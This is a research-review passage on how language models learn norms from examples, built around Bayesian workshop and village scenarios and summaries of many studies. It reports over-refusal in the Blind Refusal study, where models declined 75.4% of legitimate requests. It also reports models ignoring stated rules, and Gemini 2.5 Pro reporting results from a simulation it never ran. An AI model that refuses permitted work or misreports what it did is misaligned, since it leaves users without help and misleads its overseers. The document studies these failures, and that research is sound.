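Knowing the norm more than doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, but this doesn't show whether it could follow what other customers were doing. A model needs to watch which door others use only if it has to infer the rule.

The prompt made the model's own penalties much easier to use than other customers' penalties. It stated in text when the model had a violation mark, and it kept up to five of the model's older violations after they had dropped out of the ten-step memory. Other customers' penalties appeared only as a red X in the current image. Later prompts didn't include that image, and they mentioned the penalty only if the model had written it down. This could explain much of the gap between learning from its own violations and learning from others'.

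Memory is a less convincing explanation for the 173 moves, since about three of them occurred at every step and any one was a sufficient counterexample. Perception could explain more, because the text listed other customers' positions but not their shirt colors. To notice a counterexample, the model had to match colors in the image to positions, compare them with the previous step, count squares and check that no X had appeared.

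The answer format may also have contributed. The model had to write down one best guess, which then appeared in its next prompt. A Bayesian learner would keep several possible rules with their probabilities, and could switch to the second when the first failed. A model with a single guess has to generate a replacement, and may keep a bad rule because it fails to generate a better one, though its confidence in that rule should still fall.

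NormGym therefore shows that these models, used in this way, fall well short of what a Bayesian learner could infer from the same events. It doesn't show whether they miss the evidence or weigh it badly. To distinguish the two, researchers could give a model a written log of who carried which tool out of the workshop and whether anyone objected, along with the three candidate rules and the penalty rate, and ask for a probability for each rule.

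Half of the logs would describe the acts as the model's own, and half would attribute the same acts to other members. If the same rules bind everyone and members penalize everyone equally often, Bayes' rule gives the same answers for both sets of logs. A model that still learned more from its own reprimands would be weighing the evidence wrongly, because differences in perception or memory could not explain the result.

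## Norms that conflict with what a model already holds

In an imaginary village, people welcome guests by insulting them and scold anyone who greets a guest politely. A traveler who hears three such scoldings might still suspect a misunderstanding, since politeness is welcome nearly everywhere else. A language model given the same examples in a prompt also starts with a prior that favors politeness. Its prior on a norm is what its answers would state or imply about the norm if the prompt contained no examples.

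The model may keep greeting guests politely because pretraining made the village's norm seem improbable. Few texts describe such a place, so the model may treat three scoldings as a coincidence. Safety training could have the same effect if it taught the model to treat insults as wrong wherever they occur. But the model may also have inferred the norm correctly and refuse to act on it. It would then predict that the villagers will object to a compliment, but compliment the guest anyway. More examples wouldn't necessarily change this refusal, because it doesn't come from a prior.

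### How many examples a strong prior takes

Suppose a model's prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against the village's norm, and each scolding is three times as likely if the norm exists as if it doesn't. Each scolding then triples the odds in favor. After six scoldings the odds are 729 to 1,000, and after seven they are 2,187 to 1,000. It therefore takes seven examples for the norm to become more likely than not.

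| Scoldings seen | Probability of the norm |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.98 |

Every scolding changes the odds by the same factor, but the first four seem to have almost no effect on the probability, while the next four raise it from 0.07 to 0.87. A researcher who records only the model's verdicts would see no change until the seventh example, when the verdict would change abruptly. A model that shows no change after three examples may therefore be updating correctly.

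A prior can also concern how wide a rule is. A model trained to be cautious might assign priors of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80 to the workshop's possible rules, from narrowest to widest. The table shows how these probabilities change if the examples all involve power tools and are drawn at random from the violations.

| Violations seen | No power tools carried out | No tools carried out | No tools outside | Probability that carrying out a hand saw is forbidden |
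| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

Three examples reverse the model's expectations, but the prior still has some effect. With equal priors, the probability for the hand saw would have fallen to about 0.12. Under weak sampling, none of the numbers would have changed.

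### Reading out a model's priors

Asking a model directly for its prior may not reveal it, because models often avoid speculating about sensitive matters and their general statements may not match the assumptions they use. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted a method that psychologists use on people. They told GPT-4 the current age of a randomly chosen man and asked how long he would live. If it answered 80, a program drew a new age at random between 1 and 80 and asked the question again with that age in a fresh prompt. They ran 100 of these chains, each for 12 rounds, and took the final answers as a sample from GPT-4's prior on lifespans.

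The method works because a prior reproduces itself. Suppose a hypothesis h comes from the prior, the program draws an example d from p(d | h), and the model then draws a new hypothesis h′ from its posterior p(h′ | d). The probability of getting h′ is

Σ p(h′ | d) × Σ p(d | h) × p(h) = Σ p(h′ | d) × p(d) = p(h′)

where the outer sum runs over examples and the inner one over hypotheses. So once the answers follow the prior, they continue to follow it. If the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other, it also gradually forgets where it started, because each prompt contains only the latest example.

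With the workshop rules, this can happen within five rounds. The process starts with the narrowest rule, which has the lowest prior probability under the cautious model. In each round, the program draws one violation of the current rule, and the model draws a new rule from its posterior. The probability that the model draws the widest rule is 0.52 after one round, 0.71 after two and 0.77 after three. By the fifth round it is 0.80, which is that rule's prior probability.

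The proof assumes that the model samples its answers from a posterior, that its prior stays the same every time, and that the program picks examples with the same probabilities the model uses to interpret them. Zhu and Griffiths tested the elicited priors by using them to predict separate causal judgments by GPT-4. These priors did slightly better than a uniform prior on three of four measures. They also applied the method to everyday quantities such as movie running times, where the most common answers matched people's. None of these tests involved norms.

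In another of their tests, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and predicted how many of the next 100 would be heads. The chains ended up near 0 or 100, as if GPT-4 had a prior that most coins nearly always land the same way. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, point out that a model with no such prior could produce the same result. If it turns 7 heads out of 10 into 70 out of 100, the chain drifts at random until it reaches all heads or all tails, and stays there. A chain that starts with 7 heads ends at all heads 70% of the time, so the result depends on the starting point and contains no information about the model's prior.

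They address this by varying the starting point. GPT-4o-mini's final answers changed with the starting point, almost exactly as this explanation predicts. Two Claude models and Llama-3.1-70B settled on the same distribution wherever they started, and all the models did so in the lifespan problem.

This check wouldn't catch every problem. If the cautious model always gave the most probable rule instead of drawing one from its posterior, it would give the widest rule after any single reprimand. The chain would then estimate the prior on that rule as 1 instead of 0.80, wherever it started. This would show which rule the prior favors but not how strongly, and that strength determines how many examples the model needs.

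Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, came closer to eliciting a moral prior. In the Trust Game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to return. The researchers showed 20 models five past exchanges at a time, asked each model what share the next player would return, and generated new exchanges from its answer. The chains of repeated rounds converged even though they started at nine different values.

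People return 37% on average. GPT-4.1's prior came closest to how people play, while GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted that people would return less. When GPT-4.1 itself had to decide how much to return, its elicited prior predicted its choices better than a uniform prior or one based on people. But the elicited prior only describes what the model predicts people will do, and a model could predict that most people will keep the money while judging that they shouldn't.

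A simpler method is to read the probabilities a model gives its answers when the prompt contains no relevant evidence. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026) does this for three small models with questions about social stereotypes, without assuming that the models reason in a Bayesian way. The method distinguishes a model that leans toward the stereotype from one that is merely too reluctant to answer "unknown", even when the two score similarly on a standard bias test.

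In the workshop, two such answers would recover the whole prior. Suppose a model knows only that some rule forbids carrying power tools out. If it gives a probability of 0.95 that the rule forbids carrying out a hand saw, and 0.80 that it forbids leaving someone else's drill outside, its priors on the three rules must be 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80. The questions should use the same wording as the later test, though. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Kim (2026) had nine open models write out probabilities for choices of trips, restaurants and products. The results cast doubt on whether every model has one fixed prior.

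### Belief as examples accumulate

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's answers change when the examples go against its usual behavior. They showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 statements with the answers a certain character would give, then asked whether it would say other statements. The five characters were a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. Taking on a character isn't the same as learning a norm, but the model faces a similar conflict because it initially gives the character's answers a low probability.

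They describe the log odds of the character's answer after N examples as

log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the prior log odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α measures how quickly later examples lose weight. If α is 0, every example counts equally, and the formula is ordinary Bayes' rule. Setting b to −log 1,000 and γ to log 3 then gives the probabilities for the village. If α were 0.5, the same learner would need 40 scoldings instead of seven.

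The model's answers followed an S-shaped curve for all five characters, changing slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off near certainty. The average correlation between the formula's predictions and held-out results was 0.98. But the held-out results came from the same five characters, under different settings of a second manipulation that altered the model's internal activations, so the correlation doesn't show that the formula could predict how many examples a new character would need. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to averages over many questions, so individual answers may have switched more abruptly.

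Later examples counted for less than they would for an ideal learner who treats examples as independent. This discount is reasonable if the learner suspects that the examples overlap. Someone who has read 50 of a narcissist's answers to a questionnaire, for instance, learns little from the 51st. But Bigelow and colleagues based the discount on earlier measurements of language models, not on such a suspicion.

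A model can also produce an S-shaped curve simply by repeating the label that all its examples share. Liu gave six small models eight examples and varied how many had the same label (*In-Context Fixation*, 2026). Qwen3-8B recognized 42% of descriptions of dogs when seven of the eight examples were labeled "cat", but none when all eight were. A model that reads three scoldings, all labeled "forbidden", might likewise call everything forbidden without having inferred a norm. Bigelow and colleagues avoided this problem because their characters agreed with half of the statements and disagreed with the rest. A test of norms needs permitted acts among its examples for the same reason.

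### Reversed labels

Earlier, in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) had made examples conflict with models' priors by reversing the labels in familiar classification tasks. In one task, they showed models reviews in which every positive one was labeled "negative" and every negative one "positive". They scored the answers by the ordinary meanings of the labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would score close to zero.

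The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model of the time, fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when the labels in its examples were reversed, so it mostly followed the examples. Small models barely changed their answers. The accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but the versions that Google had trained further to follow instructions never fell below chance. This further training made PaLM less likely to follow examples that contradicted what it had already learned, but safety training could have a different effect.

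More training can also undo the effect. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) trained models on examples labeled with arbitrary symbols. Afterward, the models followed reversed labels much better than instruction-tuned models did, although none of the training examples had reversed labels. The models seem to have learned to rely more on the examples and less on what a label usually means.

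Later studies differ on whether examples alone can overcome a prior. Kossen and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that models predicted reversed labels with above-chance accuracy but then stopped improving. The models also learned reversed labels more slowly than arbitrary ones, as a Bayesian would expect. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), Krishna Kumar tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. After eight reversed examples, Llama-3.1-8B followed the reversed labels about half the time when judging whether reviews were positive.

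The results also depend on the task. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that a model did badly when it had to answer "no" if a series of steps led back to the starting point and "yes" if it didn't. Training on examples helped a lot. But in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model learned reversed labels from examples when the task required understanding a passage.

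A permanent limit would be a problem for the Bayesian account, because enough consistent examples should eventually overcome any prior that isn't zero. But a limit is hard to distinguish from slow learning, because a prompt can hold only so many examples, and Kossen and colleagues had already filled theirs. If α were 0.9, doubling the number of examples would add only 7% to the weight of the evidence, which would look like a plateau on most graphs. Bigelow and colleagues also tried reversed labels on sentences from financial news and got results similar to those for the characters. Slow learning therefore seems more likely, at least for that model.

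### A moral ranking stated in the prompt

If a prompt states a norm outright, the model doesn't have to infer it from examples. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models follow a ranking of moral priorities stated in the prompt. Its benchmark has 90 dilemmas, with 15 each about trolleys, medicine, scarce resources, animals, conflicts between people, and choices among humans, animals and robots. Ten models with 4 to 26 billion parameters chose an action in each dilemma, with and without a ranking in the prompt.

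One ranking put reducing harm to humans first, then harm to animals, then harm to robots. Another put avoiding direct physical harm to a human above reducing the number of humans harmed. When given no ranking, nine of the ten models made choices that best fit this second kind of ranking.

The clearest results come from four dilemmas in which sacrificing one person saves five. All ten models pulled a lever to do this in more than 90% of runs. When they had to push someone off a footbridge, nine of the ten did nothing in most runs, even with a ranking that required pushing. Compliance dropped sharply when the model had to throw someone out of a lifeboat or kill a patient for organs. The numbers are the same in all four dilemmas, so the models' trouble with comparing numbers elsewhere in the benchmark can't explain the difference.

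Singh and colleagues called a case uncorrectable if the model's usual choice broke the ranking both with and without instructions to follow it. Across all dilemmas and rankings, Mistral Small had the lowest share of uncorrectable cases, at 14.0%, and Command-R 7B had the highest, at 27.4%. The share averaged 31.0% for medical dilemmas. Singh and colleagues counted refusals as doing nothing. GPT-OSS-20B refused to answer 19.0% of all prompts, while the other models refused less than 2.6%.

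They conclude that safety training taught the models to avoid anything that looks like direct harm, and that this habit overrode the stated ranking. The footbridge results fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't test versions of the models from before safety training. Most people make the same distinction between the lever and the footbridge, and a model could have learned it from discussions of trolley problems in pretraining text. Safety training may then have strengthened it, but these results can't show by how much.

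Singh and colleagues also write that models can fail to follow a priority even when they can state it. In their example, Command-R 7B has to choose between a maintenance worker and four prototype robots in a burning high-rise, under a ranking that puts humans first. The model states that harm to humans matters most, then pushes the worker off a ledge to save the robots, explaining that the robots could rescue people later. The example does show a gap between stating a priority and following it. But a habit of avoiding harm would have saved the worker, so bad reasoning by a small model explains this failure better than safety training does.

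### Inferring a rule and acting on it

Much larger models also fail to act on rules they have identified. In *ICLWorld* (2026), agents had to complete computer and robot tasks while following a user's rule. Before acting, GPT-6 Astra, a leading model, correctly answered 97.3% of multiple-choice questions about the rule in the computer tasks and 98.0% in the robot tasks. Yet in 53% to 69% of cases, it identified the rule but didn't follow it.

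GPT-6 Astra's success on the computer tasks ranged from 48.6% to 75.7% depending on which version of the rule it had to follow. The paper suggests this was partly because some versions agreed better with what the agent already expected. A prior could therefore affect what a model does even after it has correctly named the rule. However, these weren't moral rules, and the tasks were hard in themselves, so many of the failures were probably ordinary mistakes.

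Two other studies found useful information inside models that acted or answered badly. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), agents on a simple grid sometimes chose poor moves even though their internal states contained the information they needed. This gap shrank after the agents reasoned. Zhang, Veselovsky and McCoy (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, found that telling a model not to rely on prior knowledge greatly improved its answers on simple tasks such as counting. The same instruction would be an easy first check on whether a model learning a norm had missed the evidence or let a prior outweigh it.

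For a fuller test, researchers would both ask the model whether the villagers would object to a compliment and have the model itself greet a guest in the village. They would also need a version of the model from before safety training.

| Why the model resists the norm | Its prediction about the villagers | Its own greeting | The version before safety training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining made the norm improbable | Wrong until it has seen many examples | Changes when its prediction does | Needs about as many examples |
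| Safety training made the norm improbable | Wrong until it has seen many examples | Changes when its prediction does | Needs fewer examples |
| Safety training taught it not to insult people | Correct after a few examples | Stays polite | Insults the guest |

The same pair of questions would clarify the footbridge results. Singh and colleagues asked the models to choose an action and justify it. If they had also asked which action the ranking required, a model that answered "push" but chose to do nothing would have shown that it understood the ranking but did not follow it.

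### When resistance is a fault and when it is wanted

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, argue that models often refuse when they should help. They wrote 1,290 requests for help getting around a rule. In some, the rule was fair and a model should refuse. In the others, the rule was unjust or absurd, came from someone without the authority to impose it, or had a justified exception. One example is a housing policy that discriminates against families. Eighteen configurations of models from early 2026, including Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.4, refused 75.4% of the requests about rules that didn't deserve obedience.

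In 57.5% of cases, the models discussed why the rule was defective, so they had often noticed the problem and still refused to help. The researchers had screened out cases where a reasonable person might defend the rule, and the models refused even when helping posed no separate danger. On this view, resistance is a fault because the model gives its habit of refusing more weight than the reasons that apply in the particular case. Singh and colleagues make a related argument about medical triage, where a model has to be able to follow a hospital's priorities even when they differ from its defaults.

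One argument against having a model adopt norms from a prompt is that anyone can write one. A tenant describing a landlord's rule may leave out the landlord's reasons, and a user can invent a few examples that make a cruel practice look like local custom. If a model adopted every norm it could infer, users could replace any of its values. Singh and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that their case for controllable models doesn't support letting users override safety behavior at will, and that deployed systems would still need outside safety policies.

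In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tried to measure whether models change their minds for good reasons and resist bad ones. They told nine models that experts or most people favored a certain answer. On factual questions, the models moved toward a correct answer 40% of the time and toward an incorrect one 32% of the time. On moral questions, both figures were 37%. But the models had initially answered only 50.3% of the two-choice moral questions correctly, no better than guessing, so they had almost no basis for telling good advice from bad. We can therefore learn little from this result about models that can already answer the questions.

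A model also has reason to require more evidence to act on a norm than to believe in it. Suppose that insulting a guest who minds is 99 times as bad as being polite to one who expected an insult. The model should then wait until the norm is 99% probable before acting on it. If the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against the norm and each scolding triples the odds in its favor, the model should think the norm likely after seven scoldings but follow it only after 11. An observer who saw only the model's greetings would therefore overestimate the strength of its prior against the norm.

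More examples of a norm that permits serious harm shouldn't lead a model to take part in that harm, because they are evidence of what a group allows, and the group may be wrong. But the model should still be able to learn the norm. If a traveler asks whether the people in a village turn violent toward polite guests, and they do, a model that couldn't learn this would give a dangerously wrong answer.

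## Uncertainty over which norm is meant

A learner that waits for enough evidence before acting has to know how sure it is, and what it is unsure about. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 40% chance that a member will object to someone carrying a hand saw out of the workshop. This could be for several reasons:

- The newcomer doesn't know whether the rule covers all tools or only power tools.
- The newcomer knows that no tool may go outside, but not whether the covered porch counts as outside.
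- The members disagree, and 40% of them object to anyone taking a hand saw.

The newcomer now sees a member scold someone for carrying a hand saw into the street. If the members share one rule and the newcomer was unsure which rule it was, the probability rises to 1. If the doubt was about the porch, the newcomer has learned nothing. If the newcomer already knew how the members were divided, the chance that a randomly chosen member objects is still about 40%.

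*Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2025) uses the common distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from incomplete knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness. Doubts about the rule or the porch are epistemic. Disagreement among the members looks random to a newcomer who doesn't know who is on duty, but not to someone who knows each member's views.

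### Uncertainty in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain a learner is about which rule holds:

H = −Σ p(h | D) × log₂ p(h | D), over every hypothesis h

Uncertainty over which norm is meant, measured as entropy, is 0 bits when one rule is certain and log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, when the three workshop rules are equally probable. The table shows how this uncertainty falls if the examples are random violations that all involve power tools. Applying the entropy formula to the probabilities of "forbidden" and "permitted" gives the uncertainty about a single act.

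| Violations seen | Which rule holds | Carrying out a hand saw | Leaving someone else's drill outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.58 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.04 |

The first violation makes the newcomer more certain of the rule but slightly less certain about whether the hand saw is forbidden, because the probability of that falls from 0.67 to 0.40, which is closer to 0.5. The newcomer is never uncertain about the fourth power tool, because all three rules forbid carrying it out.

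Uncertainty about the rule can also rise for good reasons. The cautious model with priors of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80 starts with 0.88 bits of uncertainty. This should rise to 1.47 bits after one violation and 1.51 after two, because the evidence contradicts the model's priors. It should start to fall only after the second violation.

### Measuring a language model's uncertainty

A researcher could label the rules A, B and C and read the probabilities a model gives to the three letters. These probabilities may partly reflect a preference for one letter, so the researcher should repeat the question with the letters reassigned. This is much harder when the model writes a rule in its own words, because one rule has many wordings and each takes several tokens. Kim describes a similar problem with travel destinations. Computing a distribution over 300 airport codes from token probabilities would take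 300 to 900 runs of the model, and most providers reveal the probabilities of only the top few tokens.

Another method is to ask for the rule many times and count the answers. But a model that correctly gives the narrowest rule a probability of 0.6 might still state that rule every time. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) uses the term "mode collapse" for this tendency to always give the most typical answer. Llama-3.3-70B named only two places when Kim asked it for a single destination 300 times, but listed 35 when asked once for a whole distribution. Kim used the stated distribution as the standard, so the comparison shows that the methods disagree, but not that the longer list was more accurate.

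Asking for a probability for each listed rule is simple, but the list gives the model hypotheses it might not have thought of. The stated probabilities may also be unreliable. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review that found models' stated confidence less reliable than their token probabilities and more prone to overconfidence. But *Hearsay or Fact?* cites a study in which stated distributions came closer than token probabilities to the spread of opinion in a population. The findings are compatible because the first is about whether the model's own answer is right and the second is about how much people disagree. A question about a norm should therefore make clear which of these is meant.

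Finally, a researcher can infer the probability of each rule from verdicts on cases where the rules disagree. In the workshop, the probability that leaving the drill is forbidden equals the probability of the widest rule. Subtracting it from the probability that leaving the hand saw is forbidden gives the probability of the middle rule. General caution distorts this calculation. Suppose a model's posteriors are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but it also answers "forbidden" 20% of the time when it would otherwise have answered "permitted". The probability of answering "forbidden" is then 0.52 for the saw and 0.28 for the drill, so the widest rule seems to have a probability of 0.28 instead of 0.1. A question about sweeping the floor would again reveal the caution.

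These methods may measure different things. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in the early rounds of a game, beliefs decoded from inside a model changed in a more Bayesian way than its stated beliefs, and that updating got worse over long interactions. The study scored updates by their correlation with the correct ones, so a model that always moved half as far as it should would get a perfect score. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger models update more consistently with Bayes' rule, but a high score on this kind of measure doesn't guarantee that their probabilities are right.

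### Comparing stated beliefs with an exact posterior

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether models state the right probabilities as evidence accumulates. One of their two environments is 20 Questions, where a model tries to identify an animal without a list of candidates. They calculated the reference posterior from the model's own judgments about how each animal would answer each question. Comparing the model's stated probabilities with this posterior tests whether its beliefs are consistent with each other, but not whether they are true.

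The other environment, ProteinWorld, is an invented laboratory with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt states the prior probability of each class and how the results depend on the class, so the researchers could calculate the correct posterior independently of the model, using a formula in the simple version and a simulation in the hard one.

Without reasoning mode, five open models did badly in both environments after only a few pieces of evidence. By the end, the probability they gave to the correct answer was more than 30 percentage points below the probability given by a Bayesian agent that chose its own questions or experiments.

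In one small example, a measurement favored one class over another by 29 to 1. Gemma 4 31B gave the favored class a probability of 0.643 and the other 0.357, as if the measurement favored the first by only 1.8 to 1. Its answer had 0.94 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.21 for the exact posterior. With reasoning mode on, it gave the exact posterior, 0.967 and 0.033.

The three models with a reasoning mode came close to the exact posterior throughout the simple version, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic. They also improved in 20 Questions, where Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

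Reasoning alone wasn't enough for the hard version. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly concluded that it needed a simulation, then reported results from one it had never run. It assigned a probability of 0.847 to a class whose correct probability was about 0.26. When told not to simulate, it ruled out two classes with a combined probability of about 0.42. Ruling out a possible class is worse than being too unsure, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero. With a tool for running code, the model wrote a working simulation and came within 0.02 of the correct probability for every class. The calculation is therefore no longer the main obstacle for a model that can reason and run code.

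### The same question in separate conversations

Filbry and colleagues also checked whether models' probabilities contradicted one another. Someone with contradictory probabilities can be led to accept a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% probability that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas by a certain date. In another, it gave an 80% probability that Russia would control at least 75%, which can't be more likely than controlling at least 70%.

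The researchers tested three models on 30 scenarios of this kind. When each question had its own conversation, almost every combination of model and test produced contradictions in more than half of the scenarios. When the questions shared one conversation, contradictions fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

The first figure probably overstates the problem. The researchers counted even the smallest difference as a contradiction, and they sampled the answers with some randomness, so a model might have failed even if it had received the identical question twice. The second figure may understate the problem. If a model's earlier answer of 35% is in its context, it can give 65% for the opposite outcome even if the 35% had no good basis.

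This complicates tests of norms. Asking each question in a fresh conversation stops one answer from influencing the next, but the answers about the hand saw and the abandoned drill may then reflect different beliefs about the rules. Subtracting one from the other could even give the middle rule a negative probability. It would be sensible to ask the questions both separately and together, and to repeat each one to see how much the answers vary by chance.

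### Consistent updating from wrong assumptions

In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured how far models' updates deviate from Bayes' rule, and called this deviation the information processing gap. According to Filbry and colleagues, the study used four fixed hypotheses and took the priors and likelihoods from the models themselves. Chen and colleagues tried several ways of having a model take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, but with others the models seemed to rely on a learned shortcut.

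The shortcuts often did better on the task than exact Bayesian updating. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' assumptions about what is probable were wrong, so applying Bayes' rule to them correctly gave worse answers.

The same thing can happen in the workshop if members notice people carrying tools out but never notice a drill left in the yard. After three reprimands over power tools, the widest rule should then have a probability of 0.1, not the 0.004 that a learner would get by assuming members notice everything. A learner who makes the same wrong assumption but gives each reprimand only half its proper weight would arrive at about 0.05. That is much closer to 0.1, even though this learner updates too little by its own assumptions.

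In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o and a Claude model gave posteriors close to those implied by their own priors and likelihoods, as people did. But in one of the studies, at least 95% of each model's likelihood ratios were infinite. Bayes' rule then requires certainty almost regardless of the prior, so agreement with it in that study means little. The Claude model also gave a person who had made a Bayesian judgment the lowest possible fairness rating every time. A model might therefore be less likely to state an inference about a group's norms that it would rate as unfair.

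### Training models to update

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to teach language models to update better, using a flight-booking task. A simulated user chooses among three flights in each of five rounds, and the model has to work out how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. There were 624 possible users. After five rounds, a Bayesian program predicted their choices on new sets of flights 81% of the time. Eight untrained models were right 37% to 58% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. People, who saw only 48 of the users, were right 47% of the time.

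The researchers then fine-tuned two versions of each of three small models, one on the users' actual choices and the other on the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its early mistakes.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on actual choices | Trained on Bayesian recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

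The Bayesian-trained models agreed with the Bayesian program about 80% of the time. Although trained only on flights, they also did better than the untrained models at recommending hotels (59–66% versus 36–41%) and products in an online shop (69–73% versus 43–59%).

A model learns better from the Bayesian program's guesses than from the correct answers, which are the user's actual choices. A user's choice in the first round depends on preferences the model can't yet know, so it is a noisy example of what to infer, whereas the program's guess depends only on evidence the model has also seen. With unlimited data, training on actual choices should lead to nearly the same predictions, because the best prediction from the evidence so far is the Bayesian one.

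Untrained models predicted the choices of 500 real people well from the start but didn't improve with more evidence. Van Steenkiste and Linzen, two of the researchers, explain in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (2026) that untrained models often just assume everyone wants the cheapest option, which works for many real travelers. Tests of norms could mislead in the same way, because a model that assumed every workshop had the usual rules would do well in ordinary workshops without learning anything from the reprimands.

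A later study of the internals of these models, *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026), found that the Bayesian-trained version of Gemma 2 9B matched the Bayesian program's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on actual choices. Its uncertainty also correlated more strongly with the program's (0.61 compared with 0.30).

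A model can recommend the wrong flight because its beliefs about the user are wrong or because it uses correct beliefs badly. To tell these apart, Tsvilodub and colleagues decoded each model's beliefs about the user and put them into the program's formula for choosing a flight. This raised the Bayesian-trained model's score by only 2 percentage points, to 86%, so the model was already using its beliefs about as well as it could. The other model's score rose by 9 points, to 78%, so it held useful beliefs that its recommendations didn't fully reflect.

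The researchers replaced each model's internal beliefs with different ones and tested whether its recommendations changed or stayed the same as they should. Balanced accuracy was 77% for the Bayesian-trained model and 52%, close to chance, for the other model. The replacement had an effect only when the researchers altered many layers and positions at once. The Bayesian-trained model therefore seems to use something like a posterior, spread across much of the network.

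The same training might work for norms, but a model trained only on random violations could learn to favor narrow rules even when a visitor had picked the cases. The training data would have to include both randomly sampled cases and cases picked by a visitor, with each labeled as such.

### When nobody supplies the rules

ProteinWorld gives a model every hypothesis, its prior probability and the likelihood of every result in the prompt, so the model only has to do the arithmetic. Someone learning a moral rule has to think of the candidate rules, decide which acts each one covers and judge how the examples were chosen. A model could do the arithmetic perfectly and still fail at any of these other tasks.

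Leaving out the correct rule can make a learner confident in a wrong prediction. Suppose the drill, the sander and the jigsaw all belong to a neighbor, and the members object only to people taking the neighbor's tools. After three reprimands, a learner who considers only the three original rules would be 89% sure that the rule covers power tools only, and certain that carrying out the fourth power tool is forbidden. If the learner adds the rule about the neighbor's tools and gives all four rules equal priors, the new rule has a posterior of 0.68, because it covers only three kinds of event. The probability that the fourth power tool is forbidden falls from 1 to 0.32. An entropy of 0.54 bits measures only the uncertainty among the rules on the list and doesn't include the chance that the list is wrong.

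In 20 Questions, models do have to generate the candidates themselves, which makes the task closer to learning a norm. But the reference posterior covers only the animals the model has generated, so omitting the right one lowers the model's final success without counting as an error in updating. The likelihoods are also much easier to judge than for norms. People agree on whether a whale swims, but may disagree about whether "respect other people's property" forbids leaving someone else's drill in the rain.

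### Asking, abstaining and playing safe

How a learner should act in a doubtful case depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose the newcomer loses 10 points for breaking a rule, 2 for going without a hand saw that was allowed, and 1 for asking a member. If p is the probability that taking the saw is forbidden, the expected losses are 10p for taking it, 2(1 − p) for leaving it and 1 for asking. The newcomer should take the saw if p is below 0.1, leave it if p is above 0.5 and ask in between. With equal priors and random violations involving power tools, the newcomer should leave the saw at first, ask after one, two or three violations, and take it after four.

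*Rule-Based Moral Principles* proposes a simpler scheme that sorts a model's answers into low, medium and high uncertainty and attaches a moral rule to each level. Its principles include acting conservatively when uncertainty is high and referring ambiguous cases to human experts. This is easier to explain to users than a calculation, but the level of uncertainty isn't enough to settle what to do. For example, if the penalty for breaking the workshop's rule were only 1, the newcomer should never ask, however uncertain they were.

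A good question has an answer the learner can't already predict. After one violation, asking about the hand saw would reduce uncertainty over the rules by 0.97 bits on average, and asking about the abandoned drill by 0.47. If the members disagree, though, one member's answer reveals only that member's view.

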